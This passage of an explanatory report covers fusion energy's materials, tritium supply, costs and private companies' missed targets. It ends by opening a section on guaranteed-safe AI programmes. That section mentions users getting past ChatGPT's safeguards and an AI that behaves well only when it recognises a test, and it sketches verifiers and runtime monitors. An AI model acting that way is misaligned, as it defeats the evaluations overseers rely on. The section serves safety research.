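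The planned remedy is IFMIF-DONES, a facility in Granada, Spain, that will make neutrons without a plasma. An accelerator will fire deuterium nuclei at 40 MeV into a curtain of liquid lithium, releasing neutrons with a broad range of energies around 14 MeV. The beam will deliver 5 megawatts to an area no larger than 20 by 5 centimetres, or at least 500 megawatts per square metre. A solid target would quickly melt, so the lithium has to flow past at about 15 metres per second.

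The designers want to deliver 20 dpa to 300 cubic centimetres of samples in two and a half years, and 50 dpa to 100 cubic centimetres in three and a half. The larger volume, slightly less than a drinks can, is big enough for measuring the properties of small samples but too small for testing a section of blanket.

Five partners signed the agreement to build IFMIF-DONES, a fusion materials research facility, in November 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *International agreement signed for fusion materials research facility*. The EU is paying €202 million, a quarter of the cost, so the total is about €800 million. Spain is paying more than half. The IFMIF-DONES consortium signed the agreement for the buildings in August 2026, and preparatory work for the main building began that autumn. In 2023 the team had hoped to start on the main building in 2025, according to IFMIF-DONES's *The DONES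 Steering Committee agrees to the start of the construction phase*.

Fusion for Energy's *DONES Programme collaboration takes shape* says the facility could be operating by 2034. If it is, the first 20-dpa results should arrive around 2037 and the 50-dpa results around 2038. The British and American pilot plants have target dates around 2040, so their engineers would have to choose the steel before seeing most of the results. The EU's new strategy has the same problem. World Nuclear News reports that it aims to have the rules and support for building commercial plants in place by 2034, the year the materials tests might begin.

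Until then, designers have to extrapolate. Macias (2026), in *Status and Recent Developments of IFMIF‑DONES*, describes the properties of fusion materials under these conditions as "not yet fully understood".

### Fifty-six kilograms a year

A plant that produces 1 gigawatt of fusion power for a year burns about 56 kilograms of tritium. It releases 3.16 × 10¹⁶ joules in that year, which takes 1.12 × 10²⁸ reactions at 17.6 MeV (2.82 × 10⁻¹² joules) each. Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus, which weighs 5.01 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms.

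That figure is for a gigawatt of heat. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) estimates that a plant supplying a gigawatt of electricity would need about 2.8 gigawatts of heat and burn about 160 kilograms of tritium a year.

The world's commercial stock of tritium is around 30 kilograms. Most of it comes from heavy-water fission reactors in Canada and South Korea, where some of the deuterium in the water absorbs neutrons and becomes tritium. The stock would fuel the smaller plant for six and a half months or the larger one for ten weeks.

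Tritium also decays too quickly to stockpile for long. Its half-life is 12.3 years, so 5.5 per cent of any stock decays each year, or about 1.6 kilograms out of 30. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* projects that the stock will peak before 2030 and then shrink as the fission reactors close.

ITER will compete for the same supply. Each D–T reaction burns one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so ITER will burn roughly 15 kilograms of tritium to produce its planned lifetime total of about 3 × 10²⁷ neutrons. If nobody added to today's stock, decay would cut it to about 14 kilograms by 2039, when ITER is due to start using tritium. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), a study of future fusion costs, also projects that ITER will use most of what can still be recovered. Fission reactors might therefore provide the first load of fuel for a few early plants, but they can't supply a fusion industry.

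### Breeding more than the plant burns

A D–T plant would have to make its own tritium in a blanket, a thick layer containing lithium that surrounds the plasma. When a slow neutron hits a lithium-6 nucleus, the nucleus splits into tritium and helium. The plant would then have to extract the tritium, purify it and return it to the plasma. The tritium breeding ratio is the number of tritium atoms made for each one burned.

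Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which can make at most one replacement by this reaction. Some neutrons escape through openings for heating systems and pumps, and the steel absorbs others. Blankets therefore need a neutron multiplier, a material whose nuclei emit two neutrons when a fast one hits them. Almost all designs use beryllium, lead or lithium-7, according to *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (2025). If a fifth of the neutrons are lost, the multiplier has to turn each original neutron into about 1.3 to give a breeding ratio slightly above 1.

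A breeding ratio of exactly 1 isn't enough, because tritium decays in storage and gets stuck in walls and pipes, and new plants need a starting supply from old ones. Suppose a plant with 1 gigawatt of fusion power keeps a working stock of 5 kilograms and has five years to save another 5 kilograms for a second plant. It must breed about 1.4 kilograms a year more than it burns, including enough to replace what decays. That is 2.5 per cent of the 56 kilograms it burns each year, so the breeding ratio has to be at least 1.025. To save the same amount in one year, the ratio would have to be about 1.10. These figures assume that the plant runs all year and loses tritium only by decay, but JET's vessel trapped a good deal of it.

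A plant's working stock of tritium depends on how fast it recycles its fuel, because most of the tritium leaves the plasma unburnt. If only 2 per cent burns on each pass, a 1-gigawatt plant has to inject about 7.7 kilograms a day to burn about 150 grams. The pumps and purifiers hold almost 4 kilograms at any time if they take 12 hours to return the rest, and about 0.6 kilograms if they take two. *Dynamic analysis and control design for the gas distribution and storage system* (2026), part of the design work for Europe's DEMO, gives this as a reason to keep tritium moving. Its control system also has to keep the fuel at half deuterium and half tritium.

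*Too cheap to meter?* reports that no tritium breeding system has operated under power-plant conditions. But small experiments have begun to test calculations of tritium breeding. In *BABY 1L*, Delaporte-Mathurin, Goles and colleagues (2025) describe four runs at MIT in which small D–T neutron generators irradiated molten salt. The team trapped the tritium in water, measured its radioactivity and found that the results agreed very well with simulations.

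This is useful evidence that physicists can predict how much tritium a known number of neutrons will make, but much weaker evidence about a power plant. A litre or so of salt beside a generator catches only a small share of the neutrons, so the experiment could not come near a breeding ratio of 1. It also did not test whether a blanket could withstand intense heat and radiation for years while releasing its tritium fast enough.

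The UK Atomic Energy Authority is preparing a facility called LIBRTI for larger tests. In July 2026, Commonwealth Fusion Systems became the first foreign company to join, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems joins UKAEA's tritium blanket testing programme* (2026). The company has signed up for blanket tests before running its first tokamak, which suggests that at least some developers take the engineers' warning seriously.

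### Heat, repairs and the price of electricity

A working plant also has to get rid of its exhaust heat. At 1 gigawatt of fusion power, helium nuclei deliver 200 megawatts to the plasma, and all of it eventually reaches the walls. The magnetic field steers much of that heat to narrow strips on the divertor. If half of the 200 megawatts landed on 5 square metres, the load would be 20 megawatts per square metre, about a third of what the Sun's surface emits. Designers plan to add gases that radiate the heat over a wider area before it reaches the divertor, but too much gas cools the plasma.

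In *Fusion Research* (*Issues in Science and Technology*), Robert Hirsch, who ran the American fusion programme in the 1970s, cites University of Wisconsin research suggesting that no solid material could withstand ITER's expected exhaust for a reasonable period of steady operation. He concludes that tokamaks will almost certainly fail commercially.

Repairs add to the problem because robots would have to do most of the maintenance, as the inside of the plant is radioactive and contains tritium. Stacey estimated that with ordinary stainless steel, operators would have to replace the innermost few centimetres of the structure about once a year. He expected new alloys to make replacements much rarer. Parts more than half a metre behind the wall should last as long as the plant.

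The difference matters because a plant earns nothing while it is shut down. If the wall lasts one year and takes six months to replace, the plant is available two thirds of the time. If the wall lasts four years, availability rises to 89 per cent. For a plant that costs $10,000 per kilowatt to build and has to pay its investors 8 per cent of that each year, construction alone would add 14 cents to each kilowatt-hour in the first case and 10 cents in the second. Other faults can also take a long time to fix. When the magnets of EAST, a Chinese tokamak, lost their superconductivity in 2006, its operators needed about 18 days to cool them again.

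Cheap fuel can't make up for this. *Too cheap to meter?* finds fuel costs almost negligible compared with construction and operation once a plant breeds its own tritium, though it leaves out the cost of the first load. Holdren points out that the same is true of fission, where the expense is in building and maintaining the reactor. The studies he worked on all found that it would be hard to make fusion cheaper.

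Hirsch cites a 1994 calculation by researchers at Livermore that the core of ITER would weigh more than 60 times as much as that of a fission reactor of comparable power. Weight is only a rough guide to cost, and governments later replaced that design with a cheaper one. Stacey also notes that a fission plant's turbines and buildings usually cost more than its reactor. He projected that, without any charge for carbon emissions, electricity from tokamaks would cost about 50 per cent more than electricity from advanced fission reactors by the middle of this century, and twice as much as electricity from gas.

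That estimate came from a defender of fusion, and it assumed that the plants would work reliably. Stacey's main evidence was the ITER design of the 1990s, which five review boards had judged workable. He compared fusion reactors to jet airliners, which are reliable despite their complexity. But manufacturers can test an aircraft, change it and fly it again within weeks, and they have built thousands. The builders of the redesigned ITER have spent years repairing cracked pipes and misshapen vessel parts before their first test.

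Safety rules could raise the cost further. Holdren expects that keeping tritium releases within current limits for the public will be extremely hard, but the National Academies thought designers could probably hold routine exposures to the level of ordinary fission plants, "at a cost".

### Did the tests need a burning plasma first?

Fusion researchers have a reasonable answer to the charge that they neglected engineering. Until plasmas could hold their heat, a tritium blanket would have been a part for a machine that might never be built. Testing a whole blanket realistically also requires intense fusion neutrons over several square metres, and a burning plasma is the obvious source. Stacey called the study of burning plasmas the "penultimate step" in the physics and noted that materials researchers had already spent more than two decades looking for alloys that resist neutron damage.

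This answer works well for blankets but poorly for materials. IFMIF-DONES needs an accelerator and a stream of lithium, not a plasma. It is expected to cost about €800 million, less than 4 per cent of NucNet's €22 billion figure for ITER. Governments could have built something like it alongside ITER, and designers would now know much more about which steels survive fusion neutrons. The order they chose made progress on plasma easier to show but left some questions that were cheaper to answer until last.

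A liquid wall might avoid part of the problem, because it has no crystal structure for neutrons to damage and fresh liquid can replace it continuously. *Comparative analysis of tungsten armor and a liquid-lithium film as first walls* (2026) examines this option for a laser-fusion chamber. The film still has steel behind it, so the study also has to consider how much helium gets through.

Pacific Fusion's design drives its targets with electrical pulses instead of lasers. Lasers need openings in the blanket to reach the target, but *Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* argues that molten salt could surround an electrically driven target almost completely. In simulations of a simplified chamber, a thick enough layer of salt bred sufficient tritium. This is an advantage in theory, but the pulses would still have to be frequent and cheap,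 and nobody has built the chamber.

### The next bottleneck

If the engineers are right, forecasts may become more optimistic for a few years after a tokamak passes breakeven. They should then slip again as developers start to build walls, blankets and robots, even if budgets are generous and the plasma performs as planned. If money was the main obstacle, a well-funded programme should not suffer this second round of delays.

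JET's record campaign fits the prediction, since high-performance operation with tritium revealed how much of the fuel stayed in the vessel. NIF's experience also fits, since debris from successful shots damaged the laser's optics after it achieved ignition. In both cases, researchers could see how serious the problem was only after the experiment succeeded.

The explanation is much less convincing for the early record. Homi Bhabha's predicted date of 1975 was missed because plasmas leaked, which better steel would not have fixed. Lidsky had described most of the later bottlenecks by 1983, so planners could have allowed time for them, but they had no measurements from which to estimate how much. A schedule for a 2040 plant has the same weakness today. Its plasma performance can be extrapolated from decades of experiments, but there are almost no experiments from which to estimate how long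 its walls will last.

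## The case that private companies have broken the pattern

Most fusion companies plan to have a power plant running in the 2030s, before ITER reaches its main goal and before anyone has tested steel at a power plant's neutron dose. Their founders and investors argue that past missed dates are weak evidence about these companies. New magnets allow much smaller tokamaks, which engineers can build and improve quickly, and dozens of companies are trying different designs, only one of which has to work.

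### Why a stronger field shrinks a tokamak

A magnetic field of strength *B* exerts a pressure of *B*²/2μ₀, where μ₀ is a constant. A tokamak plasma becomes unstable if its pressure exceeds a few per cent of this. Physicists call the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure beta (β), so the plasma's pressure is β*B*²/2μ₀.

Fusion power per cubic metre is proportional to the density squared times the reactivity. Between about 10 and 20 keV, reactivity rises roughly with the square of the temperature, so the power rises roughly with the square of the pressure, which is proportional to density times temperature. At a fixed β, pressure rises as the square of the magnetic field *B*, so power per cubic metre rises as *B*⁴, and doubling the field gives 16 times the power from the same volume.

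Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC around this relationship. Shankland gives its maximum field as 12.2 tesla, and World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) gives its expected fusion power:

| | SPARC | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Field at the plasma's centre (tesla) | 12.2 | 5.3 |
| Plasma volume (cubic metres) | About 20 | About 830 |
| Planned fusion power (megawatts) | 50–100 | 500 |
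| Power per cubic metre (megawatts) | 2.5–5 | 0.6 |

SPARC's field is 2.3 times as strong as ITER's, so at the same β it would produce about 28 times as much power per cubic metre. The plan is for only four to eight times as much, which by the same formula requires a β only 40 to 55 per cent as high as ITER's. Commonwealth has used part of the advantage for safety margin, and its chief science officer, Brandon Sorbom, says that other physicists sometimes complain the design is too conservative (Becker 2025, *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI*).

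A stronger field also helps the plasma hold its heat. A tokamak with half the dimensions and twice the field can carry the same current at the same safety factor *q*. Confinement time rises almost in proportion to the current, so the stronger field offsets part of the confinement lost by making the plasma smaller.

Physicists knew all this decades ago, and some wanted compact, high-field machines in the 1980s, but the available magnet coils were a problem. Copper coils heat up, so they can run at high field only for seconds. Superconducting coils carry current without resistance, but the niobium alloys in ITER's magnets stop superconducting if the field gets too strong. High-temperature superconductors, which manufacturers sell as thin tape, tolerate much stronger fields. They still need cooling to about 20 degrees above absolute zero, compared with about 4 for ITER's magnets.

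Commonwealth began with the magnets because reviewers of the early design doubted them most. It tested a large prototype in 2021 and a second type, for rapidly changing fields, in 2024. By August 2026 it had tested 13 of the production magnets that surround SPARC's plasma, and an engineer at the company described their performance as basically identical. This is the best evidence that something has changed since the 1980s, when nobody could have bought such a magnet.

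The magnets have limits of their own. The outward pressure on the coils, which steel has to withstand, grows with the square of the field, from about 110 atmospheres at ITER's field to nearly 600 at SPARC's. Heat is a bigger worry. SPARC's small size leaves little room between the plasma and the cold magnets, and Becker puts its longest pulse at about 30 seconds, because heat would overwhelm the magnets after that. Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, worries that SPARC could produce fusion power in a kind of plasma that wouldn't carry over to longer pulses or a power plant. A plant also needs a blanket and shield thick enough to stop neutrons, and a stronger field doesn't make them thinner. SPARC has no blanket, so a plant can't shrink as much as SPARC has.

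### Faster machines and more designs

Peter Turchi credited the success of electric rocket engines to frequent testing, and some fusion companies build quickly. General Fusion announced its current machine, LM26, in August 2023. The company assembled it in December 2024, produced its first plasma in February 2025 and first compressed a plasma with it that April, according to General Fusion's *LM26 Program*. The company's previous plasma injector was the 25th in a series of prototypes, according to Nuclear News' *General Fusion presses toward goal of magneto-inertial breakeven by 2026* (2023).

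Fusion developers are also pursuing many more approaches than in 1990, when governments had nearly abandoned everything except the tokamak. Fusion for Energy (2025) counted 77 private fusion companies, 42 of them American. According to Physics World, 21 per cent of firms in a 2026 industry survey use inertial confinement, and others combine it with magnetic fields.

Having many companies helps less if they would fail for the same reasons. If 20 companies each had an independent one in ten chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 88 per cent. If there were also a 50 per cent chance that nobody could make a wall that survives fusion neutrons for long enough, that figure would fall to 44 per cent, and adding more companies could never raise it above 50. Nearly all fusion companies plan to burn deuterium and tritium, so they share the problems of neutrons and fuel supply.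 Trying many designs is a good answer to the complaint that the field settled on tokamaks too early, but it does much less to solve the problems that remain once the plasma works.

Helion and TAE Technologies, a Californian company, are partial exceptions. TAE wants to fuse hydrogen with boron, and Helion also avoids D–T fuel. Their fuels would cause less trouble with neutrons but require much better plasmas.

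### The money

In 2021, the Fusion Industry Association's first survey found that private fusion ventures had raised more than $1.8 billion since the 1990s, according to Physics World. Five years later, the total had reached $14.24 billion. Companies raised $4.48 billion of that in the year to July 2026, a record for the survey, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). About seven eighths of all private fusion funding has come since the first survey.

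PitchBook, a firm that tracks investments, counts by calendar year. It puts private funding at $3.3 billion in 2025, also a record, and at $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The Financial Times published these figures on 16 September, and nuclear-news excerpted the article in *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026).

Much of the money has gone to a few firms. Commonwealth started in 2018 with $50 million from an Italian energy company. It raised $1.8 billion in 2021, $863 million in 2025 and $1 billion in August 2026, bringing its total to $4 billion. By its own estimate, that is about 30 per cent of everything the industry has raised. In late 2025, Fusion for Energy put the American share of global funding at 53 per cent and the Chinese share at 34 per cent, although China had only eight companies.

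Fusion companies now raise more each year than the US government spends on its fusion energy programme. Companies worldwide raised about $12.4 billion over five years, while the US programme would spend about $4 billion in that time at its 2025 level of $790 million a year. With other public funders included, however, public money worldwide may well have matched private money over the same period. The EU's allotment for ITER, €5.61 billion over seven years, adds about €4 billion over five, and that excludes Europe's own laboratories and all spending by China, Japan and the other ITER members.

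Private fundraising since 2021 has averaged about $2.5 billion a year, or somewhat over $600 million in 1978 dollars. That is slightly more per year than American planners wanted in 1976 for a demonstration reactor by 2005. If fusion was late because it lacked money, this funding should help a great deal. But the planners envisaged a single programme that would build its machines in sequence, whereas investors have divided their money among dozens of firms that each need their own machines.

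In an earlier survey, the companies said they would need another $77 billion in total to bring their first pilot plants online, eight times what investors had committed by then, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*. The survey's publishers cautioned that some firms will merge or drop out, so the industry shouldn't need the full sum. The median company's estimate, however, was only $700 million, which looks far too low. Commonwealth has raised nearly six times that and has yet to finish an experimental machine that will make no electricity, although some of its money is for magnet production and its first power plant.

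### Promises and outcomes

Several companies have now been making dated promises for long enough to compare them with results:

| Company | Promise | Made in | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth | SPARC running in 2025 | Original schedule | Missed; first plasma hoped for in 2027 |
| Commonwealth | Fusion power on the grid in 15 years (2033) | 2018 | Not yet due; target is the early 2030s |
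| Helion | Polaris prototype shows net electricity by 2024 | 2021 | Missed; company has weakened the goal |
| Helion | Power for Microsoft by 2028 | 2023 | Not yet due; full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |
| General Fusion | More than 100 million degrees by 2025 | 2023 | Missed; about 13 million reached |
| General Fusion | Progress towards breakeven by 2026 | 2023 | Programme now due to finish in mid-2028 |
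| TAE | Site and start of construction for a 50-megawatt plant in 2026 | 2025 | Due by the end of the month |
| Pacific Fusion | Net fusion energy in the early 2030s | By 2025 | Not yet due; building work has begun |

Commonwealth has the best record of keeping to its most important target, the date it will supply power to the grid. Drollette (2018), in *The Guardian view on fusion*, quotes its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, as saying the company had what it needed "to put carbon-free fusion power on the grid in 15 years". Drollette thought such projections might be too optimistic. Eight years later, the company still expects ARC, a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia, to supply the grid in the early 2030s. The stated wait has shrunk by about a year each year, as it should if the project is on schedule.

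But the steps before ARC have slipped. In May 2025 Commonwealth's leaders expected to complete SPARC in 2026, but the company now hopes for a first plasma in 2027. The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* reports that SPARC was expected to achieve a burning plasma in late 2026 or early 2027. That now looks out of reach because the machine's power will increase only gradually after the first plasma. Trabish (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, reports that Mumgaard described the machine as "about 80% complete" in August.

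These delays are short by ITER's standards, but ARC's date hasn't moved, so Commonwealth has less time than it planned to learn from SPARC. A 2027 start leaves six years before 2033, rather than the eight that a 2025 start would have left. In June, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics. The papers are real design progress, but they had to rely on models and older tokamaks because SPARC hadn't run. ITER's official date also stayed fixed for years after its managers had stopped believing in it. An outsider can't easily tell whether ARC's date has held because the work is on schedule or because nobody has revised it.

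Helion's delays are more worrying because its goals have changed too. In late 2021 the company announced that Polaris would demonstrate net electricity by 2024. It has since changed the goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could achieve while consuming far more electricity than it makes. Helion says it made the change because the industry had not defined net electricity well. Neuhauser points out that the term is common and has a specific meaning.

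The same thing has happened to Orion, the plant Helion is building for Microsoft in Washington state. In 2025 Helion was still promising to supply Microsoft with electricity in 2028. On its website, Helion now says only that Orion will "begin initial operations" that year. Jackie Siebens, the company's public affairs director, told a conference in the summer of 2026 that Orion had no chance of reaching the full 50 megawatts in 2028. She said the Microsoft contract requires the plant to be connected to the grid and operating by the end of 2028. Neither company has made clear whether the plant also has to supply electricity by then.

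Helion has met some practical milestones. *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that Washington's health department granted Helion's Orion plant two licences, one for radioactive materials and one for radioactive emissions to the air. These allow the company to start building the part that will house the generator. The licences concern safety, though, and don't mean the regulator expects the machine to work.

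General Fusion has made progress, but its plasma is much cooler than it promised. It reported 0.72 keV in August 2026 (General Fusion, 2026) and passed its first big milestone, 1 keV, in October. It had promised to reach nearly nine times that temperature in 2025. Its next target is 10 keV. After that, it aims to reach the density, temperature and confinement at which a D–T plasma would produce more fusion power than it loses as heat. The company plans to show this with hydrogen fuel instead of D–T, so it would calculate the fusion power rather than measure it. Its date for a first power plant has moved less, from the early to mid-2030s to about 2035.

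TAE and Pacific Fusion have fewer results to judge. In December 2025, TAE agreed to merge with Trump Media, the US president's social media company, in a deal valuing them at $6 billion together. First power is expected in late 2031, according to Fortune (2025). TAE plans to begin building the plant in 2026, but doesn't expect its next experimental machine, Copernicus, to show net energy until shortly before 2030, according to a second Fortune report (2025). It would therefore commit to a plant before knowing whether its plasma could produce net energy.

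Pacific Fusion launched with $900 million. In July 2026 it announced that a prototype of its electrical pulse generator had reached a milestone at Lawrence Livermore, according to POWER Magazine's *Pacific Fusion Says Pulsed-Power Prototype Hits Milestone at National Lab* (2026). The following month it broke ground on a research campus in New Mexico.

Companies have mostly built the hardware they promised, including magnets, pulse generators and test machines, some of it impressively fast. But Commonwealth, Helion and General Fusion have all missed their first target dates for operating a machine or achieving a plasma result. The public programme has shown the same pattern of visible progress and late results, although the companies' delays so far are years rather than decades.

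### What the companies inherited

No private machine has come close to matching the best public ones. The National Ignition Facility is the only machine to have passed scientific breakeven, and public tokamaks have come closest after it. Commonwealth, the best-funded company, has never produced a plasma in a machine of its own.

The comparison is partly unfair because Commonwealth chose a design whose plasma it could predict from public research. Sorbom says that SPARC uses "literally the exact same physics as ITER". The company's staff also learned from MIT's Alcator C-Mod, a compact high-field tokamak with copper coils. Graziano (2026), in *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power*, credits a record run on C-Mod on 30 September 2016 with helping to set Commonwealth's direction. MIT researchers had blamed budget cuts for fusion's delays in 2012, so the company is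 also an attempt to use private money to finish work the government had stopped funding.

Pacific Fusion likewise builds on work from Sandia National Laboratories, where researchers pioneered its method on the Z Machine, and from Livermore, where engineers built its prototype. In August 2026 the company signed an agreement to collaborate with the US nuclear weapons agency. NNSA (2026) states that any projects or funding would need separate agreements.

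Building on public research makes a company's plans more credible, but it weakens the claim that companies are inherently faster. Commonwealth has nearly finished a tokamak eight years after its founding, but others had already spent six decades working out how tokamaks behave. Its speed is evidence of how quickly a focused team can build a known kind of machine with a better magnet, but little evidence of how quickly the same team could solve a problem that public laboratories have not solved, such as breeding tritium.

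SPARC has a good chance of reaching breakeven if tokamak plasmas behave as expected. If radiation is ignored, a *Q* of 1 needs only a quarter of the triple product that a *Q* of 10 does. Commonwealth designed SPARC for a *Q* above 10, so the plasma could fall well short of the design and still break even. According to Shankland, operators could get there using either the full field with the plasma in its ordinary, leakier state or a weaker field with the plasma in H-mode.

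Helion has no such inheritance, and its physics is in dispute. Its machine compresses a plasma with magnets. The plasma then expands and pushes back on the magnetic field, which drives a current in the coils. If the system returned 90 per cent of all the energy in each pulse as electricity for the next one, it would break even at a *Q* of 0.11. At 70 per cent, it would need a *Q* of 0.43. This makes net electricity look much easier to achieve than with a steam turbine, if the efficiency really is that high.

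Two plasma physicists published papers in 2026 that question Helion's approach. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses, and told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude". Helion also needs the nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons, but Karl Lackner found that they probably can't in a power plant. Helion replies that it can recover energy more efficiently than historical estimates suggest, and can do so before the nuclei cool. It publishes few details, so outsiders can't check this. A measurement of net electricity from Polaris would settle much of the argument, so the change in the machine's goal is harder to dismiss as a matter of wording.

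### Who gets funded

Many investment funds have to return their investors' money within about a decade, so a founder who promises electricity in eight years is easier to fund than an equally able one who promises it in 25. Even if every founder estimates honestly, investors will tend to pick the optimistic ones, and the dates the public hears will be too early on average. Neuhauser credits Helion's bold claims with helping it raise $1.5 billion.

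Missing a deadline doesn't seem to hurt fundraising much either. Helion was 18 months past its 2024 deadline when it raised $465 million in June 2026, at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Proctor, 2026, *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*). It added another $35 million in September, a week after Neuhauser reported that it was hedging on Orion (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). The investors may have agreed to the additional $35 million before that report, or they may think a late fusion plant would still be very valuable.

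Public programmes, including the American one in 1976, had the same incentive. But companies face some checks that government laboratories didn't, such as contracts with customers and disclosures to shareholders. General Fusion, which in July 2026 became the first fusion company to list on a stock exchange, has to warn shareholders of the risk that it "never generates revenue".

Outside experts mostly think the companies' dates are too early. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, says that connecting a fusion plant to the grid "will never happen" within the next five to ten years. Loarte notes that fusion experiments have typically taken 10 to 15 years from startup to get near their best performance, and Becker found no allowance for this in the companies' timetables. NIF took 13 years from completion to breakeven. If SPARC took ten years, it would get near its best performance in 2037,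 after ARC is supposed to be running. Bécoulet and Loarte both work for ITER, whose purpose would be less clear if a company succeeded first, but Tammy Ma of Livermore also expects fusion to take more than ten years without an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme.

Sorbom argues that neither physics nor first principles rule out commercial fusion within ten years. That is probably true, but Homi Bhabha made nearly the same argument in 1955.

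### Results to watch for

SPARC should provide the clearest evidence. If it passes a *Q* of 1 within two or three years of its first plasma, high-field magnets will have done what decades of larger tokamaks could not, and Loarte's 10 to 15 years will seem due to old institutions rather than to fusion itself. If it runs at full field for several years and stays below 1, the result will also count against ITER, which depends on the same physics.

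Success at SPARC would not settle whether the pattern has broken, because engineers who blame materials and tritium for the delays also expect tokamaks to break even eventually. If those engineers are right and the founders are wrong, ARC's date will slip more than a year or two past the early 2030s once Commonwealth has to build a working blanket and a durable wall. Bécoulet's forecast will be wrong if a company connects a working plant to the grid by September 2036.

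The test for Helion is whether it publishes a measurement of more electricity leaving a machine than entering it. A plant that is connected to the grid at the end of 2028 but mainly draws power from it might satisfy the contract without supporting the company's claims. The test for General Fusion is whether it reaches 10 keV by mid-2028. One company's failure would mean little, since investors expect most start-ups to fail, but it would be a bad sign if several companies with different designs got stuck on the same problem.

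The boom also tests the claim that fusion was late because it lacked money. If companies keep raising more than $3 billion a year into the 2030s and their target dates still slip by most of a year each year, that explanation will be hard to defend. But investors might lose patience first, as Congress did in the 1980s. The founders could then say, as the planners of 1976 did, that they never received the funding their forecast assumed.

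## What provable-safety and world-model programmes promise and have delivered

In September 2023 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed building powerful AI that provably meets human requirements. They wrote in *Provably safe systems* that this "will soon be technically feasible", with AI itself doing much of the mathematics. In May 2024 they joined 15 other researchers in setting out a broader framework called guaranteed safe AI. By then ARIA, a British government research agency, had launched a £59 million programme to show that the idea could work, but the programme has since changed its main goal.

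### A model, a specification and a verifier

The case for guarantees starts from the limits of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while the roads and other drivers stay similar. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system that could recognise a test might also behave well only during tests. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want AI developers to follow bridge builders, who made bridges safer by improving the theory behind them. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade.

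The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, or that its chance of violating it is below some figure, if the world model is accurate. Without a world model, researchers can prove things about a system's outputs, such as that a controller never sends a motor more than a certain voltage, but they can't prove that those outputs won't hurt anyone.

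*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives an example of a specification that requires the probability of an AI controller harming people to be below 1 in 10,000. People count as harmed by the controller if they come to harm when it acts but would not have if it had done nothing. This excludes accidents that would have happened anyway.

One kind of certificate is a function that gives every state of the system a danger score, which is never negative and is at least 1 in any unsafe state. If the score starts at 0.0001 and never rises on average from one step to the next, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 in 10,000. Similarly, a gambler who starts with a hundredth of a penny and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever holding £1.

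Such a function can be extremely hard to find but is much easier to check. An untrusted AI can therefore search for one, and a simple program, perhaps a few hundred lines long, can check it. People have to trust only the checker, the world model and the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
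|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None (0) | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited (3) | No model needed, because the system is safe in every possible world (5) |
| Specification | None (0) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | Everything that people might want, in all contexts (7) |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee (0) | Automated attempts to make the system fail (4) | A proof short enough for people to read and check (10) |

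They say strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can run for a limited time and still report how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not covered. At level 9, it proves a limit on the probability of failure.

### How much a proof is worth

An illustration with made-up numbers shows why the world model matters so much. Suppose a proof limits the chance that an AI controller causes serious harm to one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the world model leaves out something relevant. If it does, the proof no longer applies, and in the worst case harm is certain. The overall limit is then

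0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01,

or 1 per cent, about 10,000 times the figure in the proof. If an incomplete model led to harm only one time in ten, the limit would still be about 0.1 per cent. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change either figure, but halving the chance that the model is incomplete would almost halve both.

The risk also builds up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system that researchers have proved safe for *n* steps, using a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then stays safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that acts once a second, with ε at one in a million, this lower bound is 92 per cent after a day and 7 per cent after 30 days. The real probability could be much higher, since many modelling errors are harmless, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

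The framework has some protection against this. Modellers are expected to include their own uncertainty and, where possible, to allow for too many outcomes rather than too few. Monitors can also compare events with the model while the system runs and hand control to a simpler backup if the two diverge.

### ARIA's original plan

The Next Web's *'British DARPA' to build AI gatekeepers for 'quantitative safety guarantees'* (2024) dates the public launch of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme to 11 April 2024. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) puts the funding at £59 million over four years. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped for the kind of assurance people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

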